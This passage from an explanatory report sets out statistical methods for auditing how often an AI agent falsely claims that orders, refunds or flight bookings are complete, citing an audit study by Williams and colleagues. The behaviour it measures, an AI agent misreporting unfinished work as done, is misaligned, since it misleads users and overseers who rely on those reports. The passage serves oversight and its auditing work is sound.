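(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound on the false share is almost 10% after 30 clean checks, about 3% after 100, and about 1% after 300. One false claim among 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

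Williams and colleagues did a related calculation to find how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their audit detecting it. They assumed that the audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. Their sample was more than 2,000 times the size of the one proposed here, but reading every conversation in it could still fail to reveal that an order existed only on a misleading success page, whereas a single check of the shop's records would reveal it.

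The 3/n rule assumes that cases are drawn independently at random and checked correctly. Three hundred orders from the same shop would mostly show how the agent handles that shop. Results can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. An audit should therefore cover several weeks and be repeated after major updates.

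#### When some records are missing

An auditor needs the user's permission, and often the shop's cooperation, to check an order. Suppose 60 of the 300 records are unavailable and the other 240 show no false claims. The upper bound on the rate of false claims is then about 1.2% for the kind of order the auditor could check. But if the claims about all 60 missing orders were false, 20% of the sample would be false. To keep that worst case at 2% or less, no more than six of the 300 records could be missing.

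The missing cases probably won't be random. A user still waiting for a refund might gladly let someone look into it, while a shop with unreliable software might refuse. These would bias the result in opposite directions, so the auditor should publish the number of missing records and the worst-case figure alongside the main estimate.

#### When to look

An immediate check can miss an order that the shop is still processing, but a check two weeks later can also mislead. If the agent never ordered the shoes, and the user noticed and bought them separately, the auditor will find an order for the right shoes and may count the agent's false claim as true. The auditor could detect this mistake from the time of the order.

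The auditor should check the outcome twice. The first check, shortly after the agent reports completion, tests whether the report was true when the agent made it. The second, made later, tests whether the result lasted, for instance whether the shop paid the refund or the airline ticket is still valid.

#### When one false claim costs more than another

A low overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group of tasks. The following figures are invented, for 100,000 completion claims:

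| Type of task | Claims | False share | False claims | Loss per false claim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errands | 99,000 | 0.5% | 495 | $5 | $2,475 |
| Flight bookings | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $600 | $30,000 |

Of all claims, 0.545% are false, but flight bookings account for more than 90% of the loss. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about three flight bookings. Even if all three claims were true, the 95% upper bound on the share of flight claims that are false would be 63%.

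The auditor can draw a separate sample from each type of task and weight the results by how common each type is. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, sampling risky cases more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. If 300 flight checks found no false claims, the upper bound on the false-claim rate for flights would fall to about 1%. For a single $600 ticket, it is even easier to look up the ticket number before telling the customer that the flight is booked.
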